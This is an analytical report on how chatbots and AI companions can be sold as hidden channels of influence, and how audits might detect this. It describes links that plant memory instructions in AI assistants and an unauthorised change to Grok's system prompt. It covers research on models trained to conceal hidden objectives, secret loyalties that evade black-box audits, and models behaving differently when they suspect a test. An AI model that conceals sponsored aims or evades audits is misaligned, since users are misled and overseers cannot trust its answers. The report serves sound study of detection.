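According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisements normally appear below a reply, with a label, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter ChatGPT's responses. By default, the model cannot see the advertisements, unlike the models in the Mount Sinai drug experiment. If a user chooses "Ask ChatGPT" on an advertisement, it is passed to the model. If chat history is on, ChatGPT can also refer back to that exchange in later conversations.

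OpenAI's announced advertising exclusions for under-18s and sensitive topics still apply. It identifies under-18s by the age users give and by a prediction based on how they use the service. Sensitive topics include personal health, mental health and politics. OpenAI accepts no political advertising and tries to keep all advertisements out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

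Many of the things people confide fall outside these exclusions. If Dana, the invented user, told the free version of ChatGPT about her rent increase, an advertisement from a lender that met OpenAI's criteria for financial advertisers could appear under the reply. The lender could give OpenAI "context hints" about relevant topics and conversations, though these only guide the matching. If Dana had left personalisation on, her past chats could also influence which advertisement she saw. The lender would never read the conversation, because OpenAI gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. But its advertisement would still reach her at the moment of need, and researchers have tested this kind of targeting least.

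The case for companions as hired opinion leaders depends on sponsors paying, measuring the results and buying again. That seems to be happening, at least for labelled advertising. OpenAI reports that in most campaigns, advertisers now pay by the click or have their bids optimised for an outcome such as a sale. Its published results are less convincing. One measurement firm found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 percent less for each customer attributed to ChatGPT than for each one from its paid search advertising, but customers counted this way might have signed up anyway. Another firm reported a statistically significant increase in sales for the wellness brand Dose, with two-thirds of the extra purchases coming from new customers. This comes closer to showing that the advertising caused sales, but OpenAI chose both examples to attract advertisers.

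Payment by result also gives OpenAI a stake in what the user does next. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent and puts trust before revenue. Those promises will be harder to keep if advertisements move closer to the conversation. OpenAI plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with ChatGPT's users. Erickson uses "native" for advertisements that take the form of the content around them, but OpenAI may mean something milder, such as letting users message advertisers through an advertisement, which is already possible with some advertisers.

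### Paid places within an answer

Google has gone further in placing advertisements among the results in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google extended them to ten more countries and began showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single answer for shoppers that contained four sponsored placements. Google had said two weeks earlier that AI Mode earned less, so it has a reason to add more advertisements.

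Google promises to label these listings clearly. A shopper can learn from the label that a shop paid for its place, but not whether the payment changed the text around the listing. OpenAI explicitly promises that payments from advertisers don't change the text around their ads. Anthropic avoids the question by keeping advertisements out of Claude.

Google is preparing to put advertisements in its chatbot, Gemini, in which people are more likely to confide than in a search engine. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, found that Google DeepMind was recruiting an engineering director for the work. The listing describes combining context from several messages to match a user with an advertisement. Google later made the job title less explicit but left the description in place. The listing shows only what Google intends, and its plans may change.

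Google's older advertising rules offer some protection. In 2021 it announced that it would stop advertisers from targeting under-18s by their interests, and it restricts personalised advertising on sensitive subjects such as health. Under these rules, Google limits how advertisers choose people but does not promise, as OpenAI does, to show no advertisements to teenagers or people asking about an illness.

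Elon Musk announced the most explicit plan to sell a chatbot's recommendations. In August 2025 he told advertisers that they would be able to pay to appear in suggestions from xAI's chatbot, Grok, the Financial Times reported. xAI had added animated companions to the Grok app a month earlier, so the company was offering users a relationship while planning to sell suggestions. Musk's announcement does not show that xAI sold any of the companions' suggestions.

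### When the advertisement appears somewhere else

Meta sells advertising that draws on what people tell its AI. Since 16 December 2025, it has used people's conversations with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see on its other services, such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta (2025) gives the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. When Meta announced the change, more than a billion people were using Meta AI each month. Users could opt out only by avoiding the AI, according to MacRumors (2025). Meta did not apply the change in the EU or the UK at first.

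In this arrangement, an advertiser benefits from what the user confides to the chatbot, but the chatbot itself promotes nothing. That removes the danger of slanted advice. It also makes the connection between the conversation and the ad harder to notice, because the ad for the hiking boots appears in a different app, perhaps days later.

Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show advertisements. The list does not include debt, divorce or rent increases. Meta's rule limits which conversations can influence an advertisement, while OpenAI's limits where the advertisement can appear. OpenAI's help page does not explain whether a conversation about depression could affect which advertisements someone sees a week later under a question about holidays.

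Meta did not mention minors when it announced the change. In 2023, it had said that it would use only age and location to choose advertisements for teenagers. If Meta still follows that rule, teenagers' chats would not affect which advertisements they see.

Naidu (2025) notes in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. Dana's sister could therefore tell Meta's AI about the rent increase even if Dana never used it. The same policy allows Meta to personalise advertisements within its AI products, so Meta could advertise there as well.

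### Writing pages for chatbots to repeat

A campaign that cannot buy a political advertisement in ChatGPT can still publish web pages for ChatGPT to find. Chatbots answer many questions by searching the web and summarising the results, so a clear page on a subject few others cover can supply much of the answer. Harrison Dupré's *Shady Firms Say They're Already Manipulating Chatbots to Say Nice Things* describes consultants who offer to improve what chatbots say about their clients. This trade is now called answer-engine optimisation, after search-engine optimisation, the older business of moving pages up Google's results.

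The New York Times reported in July 2026 that political candidates were doing the same. The article, reprinted in The Straits Times as *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), describes Dustin Lloyd, a Democrat running for Missouri's state legislature. Chatbots gave only basic information about Lloyd and left out his interest in helping small businesses. After he published questions and answers about himself on his campaign website, chatbots connected his personal history to his policies.

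Lloyd has used CampSight, a tool from Run for Something, a liberal group that recruits and supports candidates. Stocktonia reports that CampSight asks chatbots questions as a voter would, and can pose as different people, such as a single mother who cares about child care or a retiree who depends on Social Security. It then suggests clearer wording and changes to the website's code. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), the leader of the team that built CampSight says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them.

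He has a tool to promote, and Lloyd's experience is a weak test of it. A candidate usually gets more press coverage as an election approaches, which could improve chatbots' answers without any help from his website. Run for Something's account of Tom Steyer's defeat is even weaker evidence. Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and came third. The group thinks chatbots contributed, because they ranked him sixth among the candidates on the cost of living and often cited Reddit threads. But the chatbots may have reflected a poor reputation he already had, and he finished higher than they ranked him.

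Slightly better evidence comes from a study that Evertune, an AI marketing company, did for a public relations firm that works with Democrats. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*, the study found that chatbots kept citing Senator Jon Ossoff's campaign pages, which were detailed and clearly labelled. The chatbots refused to endorse a candidate, so a campaign could more easily affect how they described its candidate than whether they recommended that candidate. The study did not measure whether the answers changed anyone's vote.

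Evertune also estimated that people ask chatbots about 650,000 political questions a week. This seems low even if politics is a tiny share of what people discuss, because ChatGPT's users alone send billions of messages a week. Evertune may have counted only some kinds of political questions.

Both parties want this service, though few campaigns had a plan for it six months before the 2026 midterms. NOTUS reports that American Bridge, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates' weaknesses, publishes its findings in a form that chatbots can easily search. The firm Visigent proposed hundreds of policy pages for Mike Minogue, a Republican candidate in Massachusetts, and regular checks of what chatbots said about him. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) notes that Reuters uncovered the plan but did not establish that the campaign had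 adopted it.

Much of this is ordinary publicity, and some of it makes chatbots more accurate. Amanda Litman, who co-founded Run for Something, says that for a time chatbots left the Democrat out of answers about Mississippi's Senate race because too little well-organised information was available. A page that supplied this information would help any voter who asked a chatbot about the race.

The same method can spread falsehoods. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* cites tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation about a third of the time, sometimes citing fake news sites that Moscow had set up. NewsGuard asks about claims it knows to be false, so this is not the error rate in everyday use. But the tests show that someone can get a message into several companies' chatbots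 without paying any of them.

A voter who opens Lloyd's website knows that a candidate is describing himself. When a chatbot summarises the site, the same description seems to come from a source with no stake in the race. This resembles the two-step flow, with the chatbot as the interpreter. OpenAI's ban on political advertising blocks ads that would be labelled, but it still lets candidates reach voters through these unlabelled summaries.

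This route matters more for people who confide in general assistants, which may also look up the candidates for them, than for users of a companion character that never searches the web. A new page could affect such a character only through later training.

### Hidden instructions, and Grok's day in South Africa

An operator can change its own chatbot directly, without influencing the web. It can add a line to the system prompt, as Robin's operator did for the lender, or train the model to favour a sponsor. Outsiders sometimes try to add instructions too. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in website links, meant to make a visitor's AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers counted attempts, so their figure does not show whether the instructions worked.

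Nobody is known to have paid for the most famous change to a chatbot's instructions. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation early on 14 May to make Grok give a particular response on a political subject. xAI did not name the person, but it promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without a review and monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock.

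Musk, who controls xAI and was born in South Africa, had made similar claims himself, so many people suspected him. Nobody has shown that he ordered the change or that anyone paid for it, and the public could not have told from the replies whether anyone had paid.

People noticed within hours because the instruction was crude and Grok was replying in public, where anyone could compare its answers. An instruction that affected only private conversations on the relevant topic would have been much harder to spot, as the eight-week experiment on basic income suggests.

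The incident does not seem to have harmed xAI much. Two months later, the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, just days after Grok had publicly praised Hitler.

### How companion apps earn their money

Dedicated companion apps earn money from subscriptions, extras such as virtual gifts or more messages, and sometimes advertising. Appfigures estimated that people spent $82 million on these apps through app stores in the first half of 2025, and expected more than $120 million for the full year. The top tenth of the apps earned 89 percent of the revenue. These figures exclude advertising and payments on the companies' own websites.

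Companion apps as a whole earn little compared with general assistants. At its rate before the 2026 holidays, ChatGPT's advertising would bring in $120 million in about three weeks. The leading companion apps take nine-tenths of the category's revenue and most apps share the rest, so many of them could find even a small fee from a sponsor attractive.

An advertisement on the screen of a companion app is a different product from a sponsored remark by the companion. Snap has come closest to combining the two. In 2023 it began testing sponsored links in My AI, a chatbot that appears alongside a user's friends in Snapchat. The links were marked as such, so this was not covert persuasion, but the chatbot delivered them in the same window as its conversation with the user.

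Researchers have documented companions serving their own makers' interests: Replika has pitched its own subscription to users, and companions on several apps have pressed users to stay when they said goodbye. To use a companion in similar ways, an outside sponsor would need only a contract and a few changes to the companion's instructions.

The lack of a documented sale is only modestly reassuring, because a sponsor and an operator would both want to keep such a contract secret, and a user like Dana would see nothing unusual. But the trade would need salespeople, invoices and a way to measure results, and each person involved could leak it. A large, long-running business of this kind would probably have come to light by now, though a few small deals might not have.

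### When selling influence pays

A simple model helps to explain which companies are likely to sell hidden influence:

selling pays if fee > chance of detection × profit lost if detected

The figures in this example are invented. Robin's operator has 500,000 subscribers and makes $30 a year from each. If users learned about the lender, a fifth of them would leave, and each would otherwise have stayed for two more years. The operator would lose 100,000 × $60, or $6 million. The lender pays $40 per loan application, and 2,500 users apply in a year, so the lender would pay the operator $100,000 a year.

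The operator breaks even when the chance of detection is $100,000 ÷ $6 million, or about 1.7 percent. At 2 percent, the expected loss is $120,000 and the deal is unprofitable. At 1 percent, the expected loss is $60,000 and the deal is profitable.

More sponsors can change the answer. Suppose each pays $100,000 and each deal has an independent 2 percent chance of becoming public. The chance that at least one of *n* deals becomes public is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

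| Sponsors | Total fees | Chance that at least one deal comes to light | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 2% | $120,000 | No |
| 10 | $1 million | 18% | $1.10 million | No |
| 30 | $3 million | 45% | $2.73 million | Yes |

An operator earns a fee from each sponsor but can lose its reputation only once. A company that would refuse a single sponsor out of caution might therefore accept thirty. Having many sponsors would be less of an advantage if thirty deals were easier to discover than one, or if they made users angrier.

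The formula should also count only the extra fee that secrecy brings, since the operator could have sold a labelled advertisement instead. In the e-book experiment, labelled promotion sold more than promotion the chatbot was told to hide, so a seller paid by results would gain nothing from hiding it. Secrecy is worth more where a labelled advertisement would be less persuasive or cannot be sold. A companion's remark about a lender might lose its force if it were labelled "sponsored", and political campaigns cannot buy labelled advertisements in ChatGPT.

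Reputation restrains a seller best when users can see what has changed and the seller has a lot to lose. Replika's users noticed when the company removed erotic role play, and after weeks of protest it restored the feature for existing customers. If the companions had only begun to speak well of a bank, users would have seen no obvious change to protest. OpenAI would risk an advertising business worth billions of dollars if users found that sponsors were shaping its answers.

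A small app has less to lose if users discover that it sells influence. If it is running out of money, its future profits are worth little, and its owner may be able to start again under another name. Users who would grieve for a companion may also stay after learning that it has a sponsor. In these circumstances, the expected loss from selling influence is small even if detection is likely.

An employee could also accept $50,000 to alter a system prompt and leave the company to bear the loss of customers. If xAI's account of the Grok incident is accurate, one person was able to alter a system prompt at a leading company.

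An owner who wants the influence for himself needs no fee. He weighs the expected loss against what a policy or an election result is worth to him, and a rich owner with strong political views may be willing to lose many subscribers.

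## Which audits could detect sold influence

In the invented example, Robin's operator profits from a secret deal with one lender only while the chance of detection stays below about 1.7 percent. Users alone will not raise that chance much, since few of them notice promotion even when a chatbot sells aggressively. Auditors might raise it by questioning the chatbot from outside, studying conversations that users donate, examining the model along with its instructions and training, or tracing payments, which is usually the only way to show that somebody paid.

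### Asking the same question twice

A paired-prompt audit changes one detail of a request, such as the brand or the user's profile, and compares the answers. The auditor needs only an ordinary account or paid API access. To test Robin, an auditor would write two versions of a question about moving costs, send both many times in random order, and compare how often the replies name the lender.

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran a large audit of this kind. They asked three chatbots that can search the web 80 Italian shopping questions, on subjects from insurance to sportswear. They asked each question without a description of the buyer and with three different descriptions, two of which differed only in a sentence about price. They repeated each version ten times with web search on and ten times with it off, which produced 19,200 answers. The chatbots cited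 the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. They favored popular brands even with web search off, so the models had picked up the preference in training.

In a second experiment, four models ranked five product pages, one of which had its names changed but its facts kept the same. The page ranked lower under an invented brand than under the real one. Rewriting the same facts in the style that optimisation consultants recommend barely improved its rank.

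We should expect a chatbot to prefer a famous insurer even if nobody has paid for that preference. *Incumbent Advantage* found an even stronger preference for real brands over invented ones. So an audit needs a baseline, and the best one is the same chatbot before the suspected deal. If one lender's recommendation rate jumps in March while its rivals' rates stay flat, fame is a poor explanation, because the lender was just as famous in February. A new model or a burst of press coverage could still explain the jump.

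The same method can test whether a chatbot favours its maker. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured whether each company's models responded more favourably to stories about that company than other models did, after adjusting for how favourably the models responded to such stories in general. A score of 1 would mean a model was entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no such bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

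No single conversation would have revealed biases this small. Auditors also can't tell from the answers where the bias came from. A company may have trained it in deliberately, it may be a by-product of training on employees' writing, or the model may have developed it on its own. Asking the model about its bias is unreliable. In one task in *Value Leakage* (2026), much of the bias in Claude models appeared in answers that mentioned a conflict of interest, but in another task models rarely mentioned any possible bias.

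### How many answers an auditor needs

Chatbots give varying answers to the same request, so one reply that names the lender proves nothing. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) therefore defines a brand's recommendation probability, which researchers estimate by repeating the request.

Suppose an unsponsored Robin would name the lender in 20 percent of its answers about moving costs, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 26 percent. The auditor accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise. The usual approximation is:

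answers per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two recommendation rates, and the constant 7.85 depends on the chosen risks of error. By this formula, the audit needs about 770 answers from the sponsored version and 770 from the unsponsored one.

| What the auditor is looking for | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 20% to 26% on one known topic | 770 |
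| A rise from 20% to 22% on one known topic | 6,500 |
| A rise from 20% to 26% on any of 1,000 topics | 2,350 for each topic |
| A rise from 20% to 26% among only 5% of users | 280,000 |

The third row is for an auditor who suspects a sponsor but doesn't know which product to ask about. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests of an honest chatbot would produce about 50 false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5 percent, the auditor can divide the threshold by 1,000, which raises the 7.85 in the formula to about 24. With two groups for each topic, the whole search takes 4.7 million answers.

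In the last row, the operator sends sponsored advice only to the users most likely to follow it. If an auditor samples users at random, the average rate rises from 20 to 20.3 percent, which is very hard to distinguish from chance.

All these figures are minimums, because they treat every answer as independent. Answers to the same wording tend to be similar, so an auditor who collects 770 answers to one question learns mostly about that question. If an auditor took ten answers to each wording and they had a correlation of 0.1, the required sample would grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 1,460 answers per group. Using the same wordings in both groups can offset much of this increase.

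*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much the reliability of repeated testing depends on the questions. In one reanalysis, five repeats were enough to rank 250 different questions reliably by how many brands the answers named (0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect). For five wordings of a single question about gifts, reliability was only 0.27 and could have been zero. Żatuchin also warns that a provider can alter a model's behaviour without changing its version name, so an auditor who tests one group in March and the other in April may mistake the provider's changes for a sponsor's influence. The paper's first version reported results from artificial data, since corrected, and Żatuchin's company sells a tool that uses the method. Both points are ordinary statistics, though, and don't rest on the paper's data.

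### Test accounts with a past

Paired prompts usually go to a chatbot that knows nothing about the person asking. To test how misleading that can be, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same questions into their own accounts. They also put the questions to the underlying models without any history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without a history named Tesla 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent in users' own accounts.

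*How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which measures brand preferences across 102 models, cautions that results from short prompts without personal context can fail to predict behavior in realistic use. This is still a problem, although the models tested are now old.

An auditor can create pairs of accounts for invented people who differ in one respect, such as whether they are in debt. The auditor chats with the companion from each account for some weeks, then asks it the same question from both. Repeating this with many pairs can reveal whether an operator steers some kinds of user more than others. The same method can also test whether chats affect the advertising users see elsewhere. For example, half the accounts could talk to Meta's AI about hiking and the other half about cooking, and the auditor could then count the advertisements for boots that each group sees on Instagram.

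Invented lives are hard to make realistic. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of simulating a user. Adding old conversations, whether random or relevant to the question, produced less varied recommendations than real accounts did, while adding a short written profile tended to produce more varied ones. Getting a chatbot to remember a character also takes work. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) first tried to give ChatGPT accounts political views through the memory feature, but ChatGPT saved nothing until the researchers discussed the subjects with it and answered its questions. One memory took eight prompts. *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025), a study of what chatbots do with dead users' data, gave accounts on ChatGPT and Replika a name, an age, a country and hobbies, then asked its audit questions a day later, so the accounts had a much shorter history than Dana's eight months.

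### Conversations that users donate

Real users have the chat history that test accounts lack. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. A researcher can recruit users to request and donate their chat histories, then remove names and search for conversations in which the chatbot recommended something.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such donations to study what ChatGPT remembers. The 80 donors had each held at least 100 conversations, and their files contained 2,050 memory entries. For 96 percent of the entries, the researchers found no request from the user to save anything. About 28 percent contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52 percent recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure. These last two percentages are rough, because another AI model did the labelling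 and agreed with human annotators only about three-quarters of the time on personal data. Still, an auditor can use such files to learn what information about users would be available to a sponsor.

The files contain messages, times and the name of the model, but not the answer that an unsponsored chatbot would have given. To estimate that answer, an auditor could send a donated conversation, up to the user's question, to an unsponsored version of the model several times. Before their eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues similarly replayed participants' earlier conversations to see how often their secret instructions would make the assistant mention the policy.

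Their experiment also shows how an auditor could have the evidence and misread it. The average user in the hidden-persuasion group had about 65 conversations in eight weeks. Eighty donors would supply about 5,200 conversations, of which about 175 would mention basic income. Because the assistant argued against each user's view, it might seem fairly balanced to an auditor who read those 175 together. The auditor would see the pattern only after sorting them by each user's prior view. A deal with a lender would be easier to spot, since the assistant would praise the same lender to everyone.

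Donated chats can expose private information about people who never agreed to share it, such as Dana's sister, whom Dana mentions in hers. They can also include details about illnesses; *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examines the health information that ends up in ChatGPT's logs and memory. The people with the most intimate conversations, which matter most for these audits, may also be the least willing to donate them.

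### Detecting the advertisement in the text

Software can search both donated chats and test answers for advertisements. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024) built the first collection of examples by having GPT-4 insert promotions into answers from two search chatbots. A larger collection followed for the Touché shared task, a research competition in which teams wrote programs to insert such advertisements and programs to detect them. One entry, *TeamCMU at Touché* (2025), developed both kinds of program against each other.

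In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors work when advertisers change their style to avoid detection. They trained detectors on the Touché collection and had newer models write advertisements that gave factual reasons while hiding that they were promotional.

| Detector | Finds advertisements like those it trained on | Finds subtle, factual ones from newer models |
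|---|---|---|
| Language model that labels each word (ModernBERT) | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Small language model that checks pairs of sentences (MiniLM) | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, light enough for a phone | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector also raised only about 10 false alarms in 4,316 clean answers. But nearly a third of the answers in the main test contained an advertisement, and false alarms would make up a larger share of all alarms if advertisements were rarer. If only one answer in 1,000 contained an advertisement, then among 100,000 answers the detector would catch 99 of the 100 advertisements and raise about 230 false alarms, so seven in ten alarms would be false. The auditor would still need to read only about 330 answers instead of 100,000.

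A more serious limit is that all these advertisements were artificial. In the evasion tests, a model added a short promotion to a finished answer without changing the rest, so a detector may partly have learned to recognize where text had been inserted. Robin's reply to Dana would have no such place, because the sponsor's instruction influenced all of it. Heineking and colleagues expect detectors that look for self-contained passages to perform poorly when a sponsor's influence is spread through an answer. A detector of inserted text also cannot find an omission, such as leaving out the sister's spare room, or distinguish a paid recommendation from a sincere one in the same words.

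### Examining the model, its instructions and its training

An auditor with access to the operator's systems should start by reading the system prompt. Anyone who read Robin's would quickly find the line about the lender. The auditor needs the text that the software sent with Dana's messages, since an operator could keep a template on file without the sponsor's line and add the line only for certain users.

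If a sponsor paid for training instead, there is no line to read. AI safety researchers have studied a version of this problem, because they worry about models with goals that nobody intended. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and then trained it to conceal this aim. They asked four teams who did not know the aim to find it. Three succeeded by analysing the model's internal activity, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed.

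To test auditing on more than a single model, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to admit to it. Several of the behaviours resemble what a companion's operator might want, such as flattery, self-promotion, building emotional attachment and quietly favouring one country's interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

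With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. Its best tool raised this to 58 percent by dropping the chat format and having the model continue many different text openings written by a second AI. Tools that inspected the model's internal activity did worse. Success also depended on how the model had learned its secret. For models that learned from example conversations and then received the more thorough of two kinds of secrecy training, no tool helped much, and success averaged 22 percent across tools. For models that learned from documents describing the behaviour, the best tool still succeeded in 83 percent of attempts after the same secrecy training. Ordinary chat reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding, because the models displayed them in everyday replies. An outsider would therefore have a fair chance of noticing that a companion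 cultivates attachment, but would be less likely to discover whose interests this serves. The best tool also requires more control over the input than a companion app gives its users.

A narrower bias is even harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician in particular circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who tested the models from outside with fixed sets of questions found nothing in any of them unless they already knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the most successful method worked in at most 17 percent of attempts. Checking samples of the training data worked better, though it became less precise as the researchers diluted the tell-tale examples with ordinary ones.

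*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) offers a promising method for auditors who have access to a model but don't know what bias to look for. The researchers gave a small model a hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta, which it showed when asked about drinks but almost never elsewhere. An automated auditor called Petri found the preference in 33 percent of its sessions. The researchers then trained a tiny add-on to make the original model, which lacked the preference, imitate the biased one. The add-on was too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it captured mainly the strongest consistent one. With the add-on, the original model brought up Fanta openly, and Petri found the preference in every session.

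On a model from another family, the method raised detection from 8 to only 47 percent. It requires the original model and the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to each possible next word, so an app's users cannot run it. An operator that builds its companion on a published model could supply both. Talaei and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a bias is weak or was introduced in another way, and they have not tried it on more diffuse biases such as a political slant.

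All these researchers planted the bias themselves, so they knew when an auditor had found it. An auditor of a commercial companion would not know whether the companion was biased at all.

### Following the money and the change log

None of the audits so far distinguishes a sponsor's bias from an accidental one. For that, the auditor needs the operator's records:

1. List everyone who pays the operator or gives it something of value, including investors, advertising agencies and affiliated companies.
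2. Obtain a dated log of changes to the system prompt, the training data and any rules for choosing among replies, with the name of whoever approved each change.
3. Look for changes that favour a payer and came soon after a contract or a payment.
4. Run saved copies of the chatbot from before and after each suspicious change, and ask both the same questions.

For Robin, the accounts would show 2,500 payments of $40 from a lender, and the log would contain a new line about that lender. With both copies, the auditor could collect 770 answers from each in an afternoon without worrying that the model had changed in the meantime. Salvi and colleagues observe that auditing a sales chatbot is difficult without its objectives, constraints and logs. This procedure provides them, but it depends on the operator being honest or on someone having the power to compel honesty.

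The records can also expose a deal that had no effect on users, which no test of answers would find. But a sponsor could disguise the payment as a generous investment or discounted computing. A bribe to an employee would not appear in the company's accounts, although the log might still identify the change. If an owner slants a chatbot to suit himself, there is no payment to find. Finke and Casper recount that xAI's head of engineering acknowledged the instruction restricting what Grok said about Elon Musk and Donald Trump. A log could show who made such a change and when, but not why unless somebody had recorded the reason.

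### Why companions are harder to audit

An auditor can test a search chatbot by posing as an ordinary user, because the chatbot gives thousands of strangers much the same answer. A companion's answer may depend on its private history with the user. A sponsor's instruction might apply only to users who have stayed for six months, have mentioned debt, or are upset. An auditor using a fresh account would meet none of these conditions and so would not trigger the instruction.

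If an auditor asked Robin about moving costs 770 times, Robin's memory of the earlier questions could also affect its later answers. If each account can supply only one usable answer, the audit needs 1,540 accounts. At half an hour a day for eight months, that is about 185,000 hours of conversation. Software could hold these conversations, but an operator might well notice 1,540 new users with unusually regular habits.

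An operator that recognises test accounts can give them honest answers. Models may also change their behaviour when tested, even if nobody has asked them to. Finke and Casper found at least 23 answers in which two Claude models voiced some suspicion that they were being tested, for example that the user was checking whether they would believe fabricated documents. The researchers also found that the newest models were the least biased towards their makers, but could not rule out that these models were better at recognising the experiment.

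A practical audit would copy a real user's companion, including its memory, if the operator and the user agreed. The auditor could remove the suspected line from the system prompt in half the copies, ask each copy one question, and then delete the copy. This would preserve the eight months of history and change only that line, which no test account can do. The user would have to be willing to let strangers question a copy of a companion they may love.

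Even a clear bias would not prove payment, since training can produce the same bias. Auditors can't distinguish the two causes from a single copy of the model, but they can by comparing copies from before and after a contract.

Sceptics reply that a chatbot can persuade people only through what it says, so covert persuasion has to appear in the conversation, where the user has a record of it. Velez and colleagues add that the open persuasion a company would need is easier to regulate. Sample-size estimates partly support the sceptics. In the e-book experiment, full-strength persuasion raised the share of shoppers choosing a sponsored book from 27 to 61 percent. If a companion's recommendation rate rose that far, about 30 answers per group would reveal it. Chatbots told to hide their promotion raised the share to 41 percent, and detecting a rise of that size would take about 180 answers per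 group. A modest audit could therefore easily detect influence strong enough to be worth much to a sponsor, provided the auditor can get comparable answers.

The sceptics' argument is weaker for companions because that condition isn't met. Dana has Robin's reply, and everything in it is true. She could see what is wrong with it only by comparing it with the reply Robin would have given without the $40, which she has no way to obtain. The sceptics' argument is stronger in politics, where the subject alone is enough to expose an assistant that keeps returning to basic income.

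### Which routes remain uncovered

| How someone buys or uses the influence | Audit that fits best | What it would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisement beside the answer | Compare answers when the operator shows or withholds the advertisement at random | Gradual changes to the whole service that suit advertisers |
| Sponsored recommendation within the answer | Paired prompts that swap brands, then a check of contracts | Promotion aimed at a few susceptible users |
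| Chats used to choose advertisements elsewhere | Paired test accounts, recording advertisements in the other app | Which remark led to which advertisement |
| Web pages written for chatbots to repeat | Compare answers with web search on and off, and trace the links | Who paid the writer; pages the model absorbed in training |
| A sponsor's hidden instructions or training | Read the instructions sent to real users, inspect training data, match changes to payments | Disguised payments, bribes to employees |
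| The owner's own hidden instructions or training | Tests like those of Finke and Casper, plus the change log | The owner's motive; slants on subjects nobody thought to test |

Large general chatbots are the easiest to audit. Outsiders can question them cheaply, they have enough users for auditors to collect donated conversations, and a sponsor seeking wide reach would have to influence answers that many unconnected people can compare.

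Audits are most likely to miss sold influence in a small companion app that slants its advice only occasionally and for a few chosen users. Outside tests would average the slanted answers with many ordinary ones, few users would donate their conversations, and an app with a handful of staff may not keep a change log for an auditor to read. A payment might still appear in the app's accounts, but there might be no payment if the owner were promoting his own loan company or political candidate.

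## What labels, warnings and laws achieve

Briefly warning people that AI can be prompted to manipulate them cuts a chatbot's effect on their political views by about half. Laws on AI companions mostly require a different notice, which tells users they are talking to an AI. Such a notice made no difference when researchers tested it. Hidden payments for recommending a product are probably already illegal in the United States and the European Union, but enforcers can't act until they find out about them.

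### Warnings about motives

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a one-paragraph warning before a political conversation with a language model. The warning was that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can have motives beyond giving accurate information, and can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against anyone with a clear view and took a random side with people near the middle.

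Across both experiments, warnings reduced attitude change by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60). Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference.

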